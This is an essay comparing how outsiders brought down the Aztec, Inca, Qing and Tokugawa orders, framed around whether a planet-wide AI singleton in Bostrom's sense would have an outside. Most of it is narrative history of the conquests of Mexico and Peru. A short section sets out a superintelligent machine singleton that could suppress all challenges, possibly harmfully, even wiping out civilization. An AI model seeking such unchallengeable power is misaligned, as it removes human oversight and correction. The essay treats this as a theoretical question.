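# Unified empires brought down by outsiders, and whether a planet-wide AI singleton would have an outside

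## Unified orders, their outsiders and the idea of a singleton

The Aztec and Inca empires, Qing China and Tokugawa Japan each held together a region once divided among rivals. The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three cities led by the Mexica of Tenochtitlan (now Mexico City), and it drew tribute from much of central Mexico between 1428 and 1521. The Incas ruled the Andes from Cuzco, in present-day Peru, until Spanish soldiers seized their emperor in 1532. The Qing, a Manchu dynasty, governed China from 1644 to 1912. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers based in Edo (now Tokyo), held power in Japan from the early seventeenth century until 1868.

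All four were good at dealing with enemies close to home. The Mexica and the Incas had built, by conquest, the largest states in their regions' history. The Qing put down a great revolt in southern China in 1681 and in 1757 destroyed the Junghar empire, a major rival in Central Asia, as Mosca (2014) mentions in passing in *The Qing State and Its Awareness of Eurasian Interconnections, 1789–1806*. Yet people from across an ocean got the better of all four, sometimes with very small forces. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* puts the number of Spaniards who captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at 168. It is puzzling that rulers who had defeated their rivals close to home did so badly against people from far away, and a few terms help explain why.

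A *unified order* is a political system in which one center is supreme over a whole region, whether it rules directly or through tribute and vassals. The Inca state, for example, stretched some 2,500 miles along the Andes and had perhaps 10 million subjects, according to Macmillan's history textbook *Ways of the World with Sources*.

The *known world* of an order consists of the lands and powers that its rulers know of and take into account. For the Tokugawa, it reached at least as far as Cambodia. In 1683 the magistrate of Nagasaki, where Chinese and Dutch merchants traded, learned that Chinese troops driven out of southern China by the Qing had taken over Cambodia. Matsukata writes in *From the Threat of Roman Catholicism to the Shadow of Western Imperialism* that the magistrate was greatly upset that the Dutch had not told him in time for their annual news report. An order's known world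 has little to do with its cosmology. LACMA's *Tenochtitlan and Cuzco* explains that the people of both cities regarded their sacred precincts as the axis of the world, where sky and earth met. A ruler can believe that and still keep track of neighbors, customers and enemies.

An *outsider* is a power that is not subject to an order but can reach it. Spain was an outsider to the Mexica in 1519, but Castile had not been one in 1450 because its ships could not yet cross the Atlantic. The Mexica thus gained an outsider without changing themselves. An outsider can also be a neighbor, as the Junghars were to the Qing, who defeated them.

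An order *falls* when it is conquered, as when Tenochtitlan surrendered to Hernán Cortés and his allies in August 1521, or when its rulers are replaced. It suffers a *defeat* when it loses sovereignty but survives. The Qing were defeated in 1842, when they opened five ports to Britain and ceded Hong Kong under the Treaty of Nanjing, but the dynasty lasted another seventy years. Japan is harder to classify because the men who replaced the shogun were Japanese. Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived in 1853 and obtained a treaty the next year without fighting a war, but the political disputes surrounding this event ended in the fall of the shogunate, as Szabó (2014) notes in *Idegenek a láthatáron* ("Strangers on the Horizon").

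### Unknown, misjudged and watched outsiders

Of the four orders, only the two American ones literally lost to strangers from beyond the known world, and even there the description was accurate for only a few years.

The Mexica had about two years of warning. Francisco Hernández de Córdoba sailed along the coast of Yucatán in 1517, and Juan de Grijalva reached the Pánuco River in 1518. Rivera (2019), writing for a history project of Mexico's national university, thinks that news of these encounters surely reached the Mexica ruler, Moctezuma. If the Florentine Codex is right, he acted on it. The friar Sahagún compiled that work with Nahua collaborators decades after the conquest, and in its chapter *Moctezuma Sends Messengers to the Strangers*, Moctezuma hears of the first boat and orders a watch at three places on the coast. A better-known story has the Mexica taking the Spaniards for gods.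 Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, points out that one of the first men to print this claim, in 1552, was Cortés's former chaplain Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to the Americas. It is therefore safer to call the Spaniards "unknown" only in the plain sense that the Mexica had no past dealings with them from which to guess how many more might come, or what they would do.

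The Incas had a little longer to learn about the Spaniards. Francisco Pizarro first reached their territory in 1528, according to Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025), and he took Atahualpa prisoner four years later. Atahualpa received almost hourly reports of the Spaniards' march inland, according to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, but he was fighting a civil war against his brother Huascar, and he and his advisers wrongly judged Huascar the greater threat.

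Britain, by contrast, had long been known to the Qing. English ships had been coming to the Chinese coast since the seventeenth century, and by 1792, when George III appointed an ambassador to the emperor, England was what Mosca calls a "familiar country" at court. But the Qing had trouble putting together what their own officials knew. Under a policy Mosca calls "one country, one frontier", they confined European sea trade to Canton and Russian trade to Kiakhta, on the Mongolian border, and left each relationship to the senior administrator on the spot. This gave Beijing a good deal of control but made it hard to recognize a foreign power that appeared in two places. Early in 1793 a Qing official in Mongolia passed on a Russian officer's warning about an embassy from a country called "Anggiling". He did not recognize the name, and no one realized that the country was England until his report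 reached the capital.

Historians disagree somewhat about how far such confusion went. Joanna Waley-Cohen, reviewing Mosca's *From Frontier Policy to Foreign Policy* (2013), read it as showing that the Qing never realized that the British in India and the troublesome foreigners at the other end of the empire were the same people. In an article published a year later, Mosca wrote that the court concluded after the embassy that they probably were. The article is the better guide to his view, and it suggests that the Qing misjudged the enemy's ambitions, as Waley-Cohen also says, rather than its identity. Another reviewer, James Millward, describes a "massive Qing intelligence failure" about the world at large and the weakness of the coast.

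The Tokugawa watched the Western powers more deliberately. From 1641 the shogunate required the Dutch to supply foreign news as a condition of trade, and from 1666 it required the news in writing. In 1840 the Dutch governor-general in Batavia (now Jakarta) began to add a special yearly report, at first about the Opium War between Britain and China. On 20 July 1842 the new head of the Dutch trading post told the Japanese that Britain planned to send ships to force open their ports once the war was over. On 28 August the shogunate revoked its 1825 order to drive all foreign vessels away and ordered instead that visiting ships receive firewood and water. Matsukata (2011), in *King Willem II's 1844 Letter to the Shogun*, takes the Dutch warning to be the immediate reason, while conceding that the government's internal deliberations are unclear. The Dutch also warned of Perry's arrival a year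 ahead, in a letter that the head of their post delivered in 1852 (City of Yokohama, *Nagasaki*).

Information about the outside world often changed or disappeared between the Dutch post and Edo, and the Dutch government knew it. In 1688 the head of the post remarked that high officials in Edo never asked him anything about Europe. In 1844 King Willem II of the Netherlands wrote directly to the shogun, partly to get around the intermediaries, and the shogunate told the Dutch to send no more letters. Even so, the shogunate had a decade of specific warnings before Perry's ships arrived.

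Ignorance, then, cannot be what the four cases have in common, though it may well have made matters worse in Mexico and Peru. A likelier common factor is that Spain, Britain and the United States could send armed men across an ocean, while none of the four orders could threaten them at home. The Tokugawa had even forbidden Japanese to travel abroad. Advance warning of a fleet is of limited use to rulers who can neither stop it at sea nor retaliate against the country that sent it.

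### From tribute to close administration

The four orders also differed in how unified they were, which has to be clear before asking whether unity harmed them. Scholars of ancient American empires often use a scale that runs from hegemonic to territorial rule. A *hegemonic empire* takes tribute and obedience from local rulers it leaves in place, while a *territorial empire* governs its provinces directly and formally. Hansen and Nielsen, following the archaeologist Terence D'Altroy, stress that countless mixtures lie between these extremes, and that one empire may use different methods in different provinces and change them over time.

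The Aztec Empire lies near the hegemonic end. Berdan (2017), in *Late Postclassic Mesoamerican Trade Networks and Imperial Expansion*, describes how the Mexica built it on existing city-states and trade networks through war, diplomacy and marriage. According to the Macmillan textbook, they largely left conquered peoples alone as long as the tribute came in, and developed no elaborate administration to absorb them. Of the four, the empire fits the definition of a unified order most loosely, because its supremacy stopped well short of the whole Mesoamerican cultural region.

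Inca rule was tighter. The Inca state covered nearly all of Andean civilization and tried to integrate its provinces, though many local ways of producing and exchanging goods never fit neatly into its plans.

A campaign against rhubarb exports shows how much the Qing center could demand. In 1789 the Qianlong emperor was enforcing a trade embargo against Russia, and he believed that Russians could not do without Chinese rhubarb, which Qing officials regarded as a vital medicine. Between January and March he extended the ban from one trade route in Central Asia to Mongolia, the mountain passes, Canton and then the entire coast. Mosca traces the orders to the provinces, where the governor of Shandong reported that he would have to monitor thirty-eight harbors. The governor of Zhejiang recommended also banning the export of an inferior local rhubarb, which peasants sometimes used against ringworm,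 in case Russians sought it out of desperation. No Mexica ruler had officials who could have done this. The scale measures obedience, and the campaign is better evidence of obedience and paperwork than of success, since smuggling had prompted it and goods continued to reach Russia by other routes.

The Tokugawa are the hardest to place. The shogunate ran Nagasaki through its own magistrate, but hereditary lords held much of the country, and three of their domains handled most of the remaining foreign relations: Satsuma dealt with the Ryukyu kingdom, Tsushima with Korea, and Matsumae with the Ainu in the north. Leaving diplomacy to vassals is some way from close administration, but the lords were plainly subordinate, and Edo set the rules on who might trade. The Tokugawa seem to belong somewhere in the middle, probably nearer to the Incas than to the Qing, although foreign relations alone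 are weak evidence of how a government ran the rest of the country.

### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with one supreme decision-maker. Its powers would include preventing any threat, from inside or outside, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The four historical orders had a fair amount of control over their domains, in differing degrees, but each turned out to be unable to prevent every threat to its existence and supremacy.

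The definition leaves the form of the agency open. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom adds a case with no government at all, a moral code that enforces itself. The code might tell its followers to favor one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can check who complies, the remaining holdouts do better by joining, and the code may become universal. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate behavior across the whole world, the code and its followers form a singleton. A set of values that all advanced cultures reached independently would also qualify. All of these count as singletons because they can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race. In an Effective Altruism Forum entry, Pablo states the requirement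 more loosely, saying that humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent.

A singleton could contain many independent groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, almost unnoticed by the people living under it. A singleton could also be harmful. The LessWrong entry *Singleton*, by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, allows for one that wipes out civilization on coming to power.

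Bostrom holds that a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton as long as alien civilizations or self-governing colonies in space lie within the planet's reach. The colonies only have to be independent and close enough, the same two conditions that make a power an outsider, and need not be hostile or even strong. Bostrom also allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. Whether a ruler of the whole planet is a singleton therefore depends partly on who else is out there and how far they can travel, as it did for the Mexica before 1517.

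An outside can also help people who live under a bad government. Bostrom notes that when one state among many stagnates or turns ruinous, competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, its people may emigrate, and foreign ideas and technology may seep in. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton. He thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and that the singleton might then remain stable forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress internal challenges. He sets no such condition for external challenges, because a singleton by definition can already deal with them.

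It follows trivially that no outsider could bring down a singleton. The harder question is whether an AI that ruled the whole planet would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, or only a very large unified order that had not yet met its outsider. The two questions to answer are therefore whether unity itself made the Aztec, Inca, Qing and Tokugawa orders easier to bring down, and whether a planet-wide AI would have any outsider at all.

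## The Aztec empire and the subjects who joined the Spaniards

Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan ruled the Aztec Empire together in a league that historians call the Triple Alliance. By the early sixteenth century, the alliance took tribute from perhaps six million people. Conquered towns owed it goods and labor every year and had to send men when it went to war.

The Mexica left local rulers in place largely because closer control would have required too many resources, according to a HistoryNet article first published in *Military History* in 2007. Garrisons in every town would have kept the army occupied. Food also limited how far the army could go, because Mexico had no draft animals or wheeled vehicles and porters had to carry everything. With one porter for every two soldiers, an army had food for eight days, enough for three days' march, a day of battle, a day of rest and three days'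 march home. A column of 8,000 men covered about 12 miles a day, so it could fight only about 36 miles from its base. The Mexica struck hundreds of miles from home by making tributary towns along the way feed them. If a town changed sides, they could lose the use of a road as well as the town's tribute.

The same limits protected the larger enemies of the Mexica. A confederacy could retreat into its own territory, where nobody would feed a Mexica army. Long wars also brought in little tribute, which the king needed to satisfy the high nobles who had chosen him. So the Mexica gradually took such an enemy's allies and outlying land. By 1519 they had been at war with Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces east of Tenochtitlan, for nearly sixty years and had surrounded it. The HistoryNet article estimates that Tlaxcala had perhaps two more decades of independence left. Strictly speaking, Tlaxcala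 was also an outsider, but the Mexica knew how to contain it.

### From the coast to Tenochtitlan

Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 with 553 soldiers, 110 sailors and 16 horses, by another HistoryNet article's count. He was defying the governor of Cuba and risked execution if he returned with nothing. On the Maya coast he acquired an interpreter, an enslaved young woman named Malinche, who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. History texts have only recently begun to count her among the reasons for his success, according to the American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas*. His first ally was the Totonac city of Cempoala, near the Gulf coast, which resented paying tribute to the Mexica.

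In July Cortés scuttled his ships so that his men could not turn back, and in August he marched inland with about 300 Spaniards, 50 Totonac warriors and 200 porters. The Tlaxcalans attacked him, and in the first battle they pretended to retreat and drew the Spaniards into an ambush by some 3,000 men. More attacks followed, including one at night, when Spanish gunners could not see their targets. By the end of the fighting, 50 of the 300 Spaniards were dead and most of the others were wounded. HistoryNet's article on Tlaxcala calculates from the number of porters that Cortés could have brought ammunition for only seven to twelve hours of hard fighting, so the Tlaxcalans could have defeated him just by keeping him surrounded.

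They made peace instead, and historians explain this in different ways. The HistoryNet article points first to a rivalry between two Tlaxcalan rulers, Maxixcatl and Xicotencatl the Elder, whose son commanded the army. When the attacks failed to finish off the Spaniards, Maxixcatl prevailed in the council and withdrew his troops. The Tlaxcalans had also seen what Spanish guns and crossbows did to their ranks. In Mesoamerican battles both sides had the same weapons, and the larger army usually won by extending its line around the smaller one. A few Spaniards could break an enemy line, and thousands of Tlaxcalans could then go through the gap. The article presents this as a worked-out plan, but that may be partly hindsight, since it matches how the allies later fought.

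In *Burying the White Gods*, Camilla Townsend gives a grimmer reason for the Tlaxcalans' alliance with Cortés. Cortés wrote that he had burned more than ten of their villages, one with over three thousand houses, and that they preferred to become vassals of Charles V rather than have their homes destroyed and their families killed. He had good reason to describe an alliance as a submission, but the burnings probably helped Maxixcatl's case for joining him.

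In November the Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan without a battle. Moctezuma had tried to buy them off with an offer of yearly tribute, and he had apparently ordered at least two attacks on them while they were still far away. Townsend thinks Moctezuma could not risk a battle outside his capital, because even a victory might have cost so many lives that the neighboring peoples, who put up with the Mexica in exchange for peace, would have stopped obeying. López de Gómara, Cortés's former chaplain, gave much the same explanation in the sixteenth century, writing that Moctezuma feared an immediate uprising by the Otomí, the Tlaxcalans and many others.

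Cortés told Charles V that he had arrested Moctezuma within a week of reaching Tenochtitlan and ruled the empire through him for more than five months. Townsend, following the historian Francis Brooks, dates the arrest to April 1520. Cortés sent nobody news of his triumph during those months, although he had men who could build ships, and his letter describes Moctezuma as a prisoner at one moment and in control the next. Cortés also had a legal motive to date the arrest earlier. Charles could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so it helped if Moctezuma had sworn loyalty before his people fought back. In April, Cortés had an urgent reason to seize Moctezuma, because Captain Pánfilo de Narváez had just landed with a larger Spanish force to arrest Cortés.

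Cortés marched to the coast and won over Narváez's men. While he was away, the Spaniards he had left in Tenochtitlan attacked warriors dancing at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. After Cortés returned, Moctezuma, now in irons, called from a rooftop for the Mexica to stop fighting. Moctezuma died at the end of June. Spanish writers said his own people had stoned him, while several Nahua accounts blame the Spaniards. Historians have not settled the matter.

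On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled along the causeways that joined the island city to the shore. Townsend estimates that between 400 and 600 of them died, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. Other estimates are as high as 1,200 Spaniards and about 4,000 Tlaxcalans.

### The return and the siege

The survivors beat off their pursuers at Otumba a week later and struggled back to Tlaxcala, where the Tlaxcalans took them in. This is probably the best evidence that the Tlaxcalans were fighting a war of their own. They could have killed the Spaniards or traded them for peace with the Mexica, and they had less reason to fear the Spaniards than at any time since the previous September.

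Other towns needed more persuading. Cortés attacked those that stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan and spared those that joined him. The Mexica offered a year's relief from tribute to towns that kept away from the Spaniards, but Townsend remarks that this reward was distant when mounted lancers were riding through town. Seven ships arrived with men and supplies in the middle of 1520, and three more came early in 1521. During the same months smallpox killed many of the Mexica and many of the Spaniards' allies.

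Cortés could not take an island city while Mexica canoes controlled the lake. Carpenters in Tlaxcala made the parts for thirteen brigantines, small warships with sails and oars, and porters carried them over the mountains to Texcoco, on the lakeshore. Texcoco was one of the empire's three ruling cities, but part of its royal family had joined the Spaniards. On 28 April 1521 Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and musketeers, about 700 foot soldiers and 18 guns.

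The siege began in late May and lasted until 13 August. The brigantines sank canoes and covered the men on the causeways. Cortés wrote to Charles V that he had 200 Spanish foot soldiers in his own camp and more than 250 men aboard the ships (letter excerpted in Fitch 2004 as *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan*). On land, the attackers tore down houses and filled in canals, because horses needed firm ground and the defenders used every gap in the causeways. The Spaniards' allies must have done most of this work.

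Towns that had paid tribute to the Mexica kept changing sides. The people of the lakeside town of Xochimilco and several Otomí villages offered themselves to Cortés and apologized for taking so long, according to a passage in Fitch's *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies*. In a passage from Fitch's *Cortes Decides to Destroy Tenochtitlan*, Cortés wrote that he told them to come armed for an assault in two days, to find out whether they were true allies.

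At the end of June the Mexica trapped a column inside the city, captured at least forty Spaniards and sacrificed them. Many of the allies went home but later came back. Townsend suspects that they returned because the Spaniards had new supplies. In Cortés's account, a messenger brings news of another ship, along with powder and crossbows, and in the next sentence the surrounding country sides with him. The usual explanation is that Mexica priests had promised a great victory within eight days and it did not happen. Townsend's explanation seems plausible, though it was also the one that flattered Cortés most, since the supplies were his.

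By the end the attackers held seven eighths of the city, and Cortés wrote that he saw half-eaten roots and bark in the streets (Fitch, *Spaniards Construct Catapult Battering Ram*). He estimated that more than fifty thousand people had died of hunger, disease or drinking salt water. When the survivors came out, he wrote, he posted Spaniards in every street to stop his allies from killing them. This passage, from the American Historical Association's *Cortes Begs Mexicas to Surrender*, calls for some caution because it makes him look merciful. It also suggests that by August 1521 he had limited control over most of the army he claimed to command.

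### How many fought

The number of Spaniards is fairly well established. Cortés's April count totals just over 900, and HistoryNet's article on his generalship gives 1,300 as the most he ever commanded.

The number of allies is much less certain. Cortés wrote that 35,000 or 40,000 accompanied one of his divisions (American Historical Association, *Cortes Begins to Retake Tenochtitlan with Brigantines*) and claimed to have mustered more than 150,000 warriors on a single day (American Historical Association, *Cortes Tries to Take Tenochtitlan*). A Tlaxcalan ruler gave a total of 20,000, and modern estimates run from 50,000 to 200,000. The Spaniards were therefore somewhere between half a percent and six percent of the besieging army. By one estimate, the defenders had about 80,000 warriors, and Townsend puts the city's population at a quarter of a million.

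Conquistadors hoped for land and money from the crown, and they exaggerated the size of the armies they faced and the number of enemies they killed. Bernal Díaz, who marched with Cortés, credited the Tlaxcalans with 50,000 warriors in 1519, and the Spaniards claimed to have killed twenty or more of them for every man they lost. Cortés's figures for his own allies are harder to judge. A captain who wants credit for a victory has a reason to play down the help he received, which makes his large numbers more believable. But he also had a reason to exaggerate, because his third letter, dated 15 May 1522 in *Letters of Cortes* (1908), was addressed to King Charles, whose approval he needed, and each new ally was also a new vassal for the king. The Tlaxcalans had a reason to exaggerate too, because they later used their part in the war to ask the Spanish crown for privileges.

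### The few hundred and the white god

The older account leaves most of these people out. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vinci Non Possum* (1940) credits the victory to Cortés's "indomitable will" and a force of never more than 600 Spaniards, facing hundreds of thousands of hostile Indians. Cortés himself counted about one and a half times that many Spaniards in April 1521. The writer knew that the empire had internal enemies, but he listed their use, as "utilization of domestic stresses," among the elements of Cortés's success.

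This version makes the victory look almost miraculous, and the idea that the Mexica took Cortés for a god helps explain it. In the usual story, the god Quetzalcoatl had gone away to the east and promised to return in a certain year, and Cortés happened to arrive then. Townsend finds almost nothing to support this. Cortés never claimed it in his letters. The historian Susan Gillespie examined every sixteenth-century text that mentions Quetzalcoatl and found that the complete story did not exist until Sahagún compiled the Florentine Codex in the 1560s. Earlier texts contain pieces of it, often about a mortal hero called Huemac or Topiltzin. In the codex, Moctezuma's people take an earlier captain, Grijalva, for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which undermines the supposed coincidence of dates. Cholula, the one city of the empire where Quetzalcoatl was especially important, was also the only one to mount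 a concerted attack on Cortés on his way to the capital.

The Nahuas called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god," but the word had a wider meaning that included dangerous spirits and people who impersonated gods in ceremonies. Bernal Díaz writes that Cortés once sent a party of Indians off with Heredia, an old musketeer with a scarred face, one blind eye and a bad leg, and that their chiefs told other towns they were bringing a *teotl* to kill the Mexica. The story makes little sense if the word simply meant "god." Townsend thinks the chiefs meant something like a bizarre sorcerer who might be useful against their overlords.

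She also has an explanation for why Nahua writers later repeated the legend. The young men who helped Sahagún were sons and grandsons of the city's elite, whom people could blame for failing to see the disaster coming. Omens and a returning god gave their families an excuse. The same codex becomes far more down-to-earth once the fighting starts. In one passage the Spaniards build a catapult, the stone falls almost straight down, and they argue, jabbing their fingers toward one another's faces.

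Townsend's case against the story that Cortés was taken for a returning god is strong. She has less evidence of what people on the coast thought in the first few weeks, because no Nahua text from the 1520s survives, and some scholars still regard the question as open. Moctezuma's behavior is better evidence of his own beliefs. He sent painters to record the number of men, horses and boats, and had messengers report on the Spaniards all the way to the capital.

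### Weapons, ships and allies

Since the 1990s many historians have described the war as largely a fight among Mesoamericans. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews several books that take this approach, called New Conquest History. One of them, by Stefan Rinke, treats the siege as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* did much to popularize the approach, now regrets having written "native allies," because it was often local leaders who forged the alliances. In a later book, reviewed by HistoryNet, he calls Cortés "a mediocre captain." Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, concludes that the war was above all a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards exploited.

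*Indian conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk, 2007) collects studies of the native soldiers who fought in Mexico and Central America. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of the volume, the historians who had played down these soldiers, for different reasons, included both Spanish scholars who wanted to justify Madrid's rule and anti-Spanish postcolonial scholars.

Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or lost to greater numbers without their allies, but she thinks Spanish technology won and kept those allies. Steel armor stopped most arrows, crossbow bolts went through cotton armor, and three horses could turn a dire situation into a rout of the enemy. In the campaign after the Spaniards fled the city, Cortés fought many battles over several weeks before he lost his first man.

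The events of 1520 are a useful test, because Cortés had roughly as many Spaniards in Tenochtitlan that June, after Narváez's men joined him, as he had at the siege a year later. They had steel, guns and horses, and they lost perhaps half their number in one night. The city's streets and canals took away much of the advantage of horses. In 1521 he came back with warships and tens of thousands more allies, and he leveled the buildings as he went. Smallpox had struck in between, so the comparison proves less than one would like, but it does suggest that Spanish weapons could not have taken Tenochtitlan by themselves. That is also the view in Macmillan's *Why Did Cortés Win?*

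Tlaxcala probably could not have won without the Spaniards either, since it had been losing ground for decades. The two sides of the debate mostly disagree about how far to look ahead. If the Tlaxcalans had kept fighting in September 1519, Cortés would probably have died, and the Mexica would have kept their empire for the time being. Townsend answers that another expedition would soon have followed. She considers ships more important than any weapon because they could bring endless reinforcements. She is probably right about the following decades, but she calls the conquest "inevitable," which is a strong claim when it depends on hypothetical expeditions.

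### An army already in the country

The Tlaxcalans and the tributary towns gave Cortés nearly all his soldiers, along with food, porters and a safe place to retreat to. Before he came, a town that revolted alone could expect the Mexica to crush it, so even resentful towns mostly paid tribute. The Spaniards gave them somebody to join. Each town that joined made it safer for the next to do the same, and harder for the Mexica to feed an army on the march. Because the Mexica had left local rulers in place, one ruler's decision could bring over a whole town, with its warriors and stores.

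Subject rulers joined the Spaniards for reasons besides resentment. Some joined after Cortés had burned their neighbors' houses, and Xochimilco waited until the siege was under way. A ruler who changed sides needed his own soldiers and some reason to think the outsider might win, and a grudge made the choice easier.

Joining the Spaniards did not make these peoples free for long either. Nahua, Zapotec and Mixtec soldiers went on to fight in the conquest of Guatemala, and Matthew (2012), in an excerpt from *Memories of Conquest*, asks what they expected to gain from the partnership. The Kaqchikel Maya, who joined the Spaniards there in 1524, later rose against them and lost. The Tlaxcalans kept some privileges but also became subjects of Spain.

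An outsider can raise an army in this way only if a political order contains or borders on people who would fight it, and if those people and the outsider can reach each other. Both conditions held in Mexico. Cempoala lay near the coast where Cortés landed, Tlaxcala lay between there and Tenochtitlan, and Malinche could speak to the people in both places. Charles V also faced rebellion in 1520, when many Castilian towns were in open revolt while Cortés was recovering in Tlaxcala, but the Mexica did not know about the revolt and had no ships that could cross the Atlantic.

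## The Inca empire and the capture of its ruler

In Peru, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, and for eight months much of the empire went on obeying Atahualpa while he collected treasure for his captors. By contrast, Cortés had to win over central Mexico one town at a time. He gained less from capturing Moctezuma, partly because the Inca state could send orders to its provinces in a way the Aztec Empire could not.

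Lakeman puts the number of ethnic Incas at about 100,000, roughly 1% of the people they ruled. The Incas taxed their subjects mainly in labor. Households took turns farming state land, weaving, building and serving in the army, and much of what they produced went into storehouses along the roads. An Inca army could eat from these stores, whereas Mexica armies far from home had relied on tributary towns for food.

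Pizarro's brother Hernando saw these arrangements at work early in 1533 and described them later that year in his *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo*. He thought no roads in Christendom were as beautiful as those in the mountains. Most were paved, and every stream had a bridge. Storekeepers recorded deliveries as knots on cords, and when they gave the Spaniards maize or firewood they untied knots to match. Atahualpa told Francisco Pizarro that relay runners could carry news from Cajamarca, in the northern highlands, to Cuzco in five days, while one man making the whole journey needed fifteen.

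The Incas also moved whole communities to prevent revolts in conquered land. When the town of Tumebamba, in what is now Ecuador, resisted Atahualpa, he killed its people, and his generals sent four thousand married men from Cuzco to resettle it.

Governors, generals and state priests all answered to the emperor, who claimed descent from the Sun. Many towns had images of Atahualpa's father, Huayna Capac. But the emperor's political and religious authority had gaps. Hernando Pizarro reported that people along the coast paid tribute to the great shrine of Pachacamac and not to Cuzco. World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* goes further and describes a "politically fragile and loose integration of conquered states" that obeyed because the Incas were militarily stronger. Officials carried out the emperor's orders efficiently, but many of the people they governed would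 have been glad to see the Incas go.

### The war between the brothers

Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, perhaps of a disease that had arrived ahead of the Spaniards. Sheppard writes in *The Inca Civil War* that the throne went to his elder son Huascar, then 31 and living in Cuzco, while Atahualpa, who had been campaigning with their father in the north, stayed in Quito. Atahualpa later told the Spaniards that his father had left him Quito, and that Huascar had attacked him after seven years of peace between the brothers. This account comes from the winner of the war, and a common modern chronology starts the war in 1529, which leaves less room for a long peace.

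Atahualpa's generals Quisquis and Chalcuchimac marched south with about forty thousand men, by his count. In April 1532 they destroyed Huascar's army near Cuzco and captured him. Atahualpa followed at a distance, and LaRosa and Mejía write that he had stopped at Cajamarca to set up a capital.

Pizarro reached Cajamarca about seven months after the decisive battle of the civil war, so the usual remark that he arrived during the war is slightly inaccurate. One side had won, and the other hated the victors. Many people in the south regarded the winning army as foreigners from Quito. The Cañari, whose chief town was Tumebamba, had even more reason to hate them, and one of their chiefs, Vilchumlay, had already gone to the coast to make an alliance with Pizarro.

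### Cajamarca, November 1532

Pizarro and his men climbed into the Andes from San Miguel, a settlement he had founded near the coast. Hernando wrote that Inca soldiers could easily have stopped them, because horses could not leave the mountain road. The Spaniards passed an undefended stone fort at a narrow point. Atahualpa sent them ten llamas and asked what day they would arrive.

Atahualpa had reports on the strangers but drew the wrong conclusion from them. A chief near San Miguel claimed to have killed three Spaniards and a horse. An officer who had visited Pizarro's camp said that the Spaniards unsaddled their horses at night and that two hundred men could defeat them all. "The Inca were overconfident," says the art historian Adam Herring in an article from his university, SMU. The writer Kim MacQuarrie, in World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas*, thinks Atahualpa was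 probably curious, and he could easily have been both.

The Spaniards entered Cajamarca on Friday, 15 November, and found the town nearly empty. Long halls with many doors stood around its walled square, which had only two gates. Atahualpa was camped a league away with perhaps thirty thousand men. Pizarro sent the captain Hernando de Soto to him with some fifteen horsemen. Pizarro's brother Hernando warned that losing the best riders could lead to disaster, then followed with twenty more. Atahualpa kept his eyes on the ground until he heard that the second visitor was Pizarro's brother. He then suggested that the Spaniards help him against some rebels, and Hernando Pizarro replied that ten horsemen would be enough. Hernando Pizarro wrote that Atahualpa smiled "like a man who did not think so much of us."

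The next day Pizarro hid his horsemen in the halls, placed two small guns in a fort beside the square, and kept about twenty men with him to take Atahualpa alive. Atahualpa set out at noon but stopped just short of the town, pitched his tents and sent word that he would come in the morning. Pizarro begged him to come at once, saying he would not eat supper until his guest arrived. Atahualpa then left his armed men behind and came in on a litter with five or six thousand attendants, who carried only slings, stones and small darts under their shirts, according to Hernando Pizarro.

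Atahualpa found the square apparently deserted. A friar, Vicente de Valverde, came out with an interpreter, spoke about Christianity and showed him a religious book. Atahualpa threw it to the ground and said that he would not leave until the Spaniards had returned everything they had taken in his land. Valverde reported this to Pizarro, and the Spaniards fired their guns and charged on horseback. People trying to escape broke down part of the wall. Pizarro could not pull Atahualpa off his litter until the Spaniards had killed the men carrying it. The only Spanish wound Hernando mentioned was a cut on Pizarro's hand from one of his own men.

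Pizarro's secretary, Francisco Xérez, estimated that the fighting lasted half an hour and killed two thousand people. His book came out in Seville in 1534, and Brown University's *Francisco Xérez, Verdadera relación de la conquista del Perú* calls it the most influential of the early accounts. Xérez and Hernando both needed to explain why they had attacked a visiting king, and both suggested that Atahualpa had planned to attack first. Hernando added that Atahualpa's messengers had told some servant girls to flee. The Spaniards may well have believed that he planned an attack, but a ruler with thirty thousand soldiers had no need to walk into an enclosed square with a crowd carrying slings, and Atahualpa had tried to postpone the visit until the next morning.

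### What Pizarro knew and Atahualpa did not

Spaniards in the Americas had often begun a conquest by seizing the local chief. The best-known case was Cortés's capture of Moctezuma in 1519 or 1520, and Pizarro had recently held the lord of the island of Puná, off the coast of present-day Ecuador. Cortés's letters had been in print since 1522, and Pizarro was in Spain in 1529, when he obtained his license to conquer Peru. He could easily have learned how Moctezuma was captured, though nobody can show exactly what he copied from Cortés.

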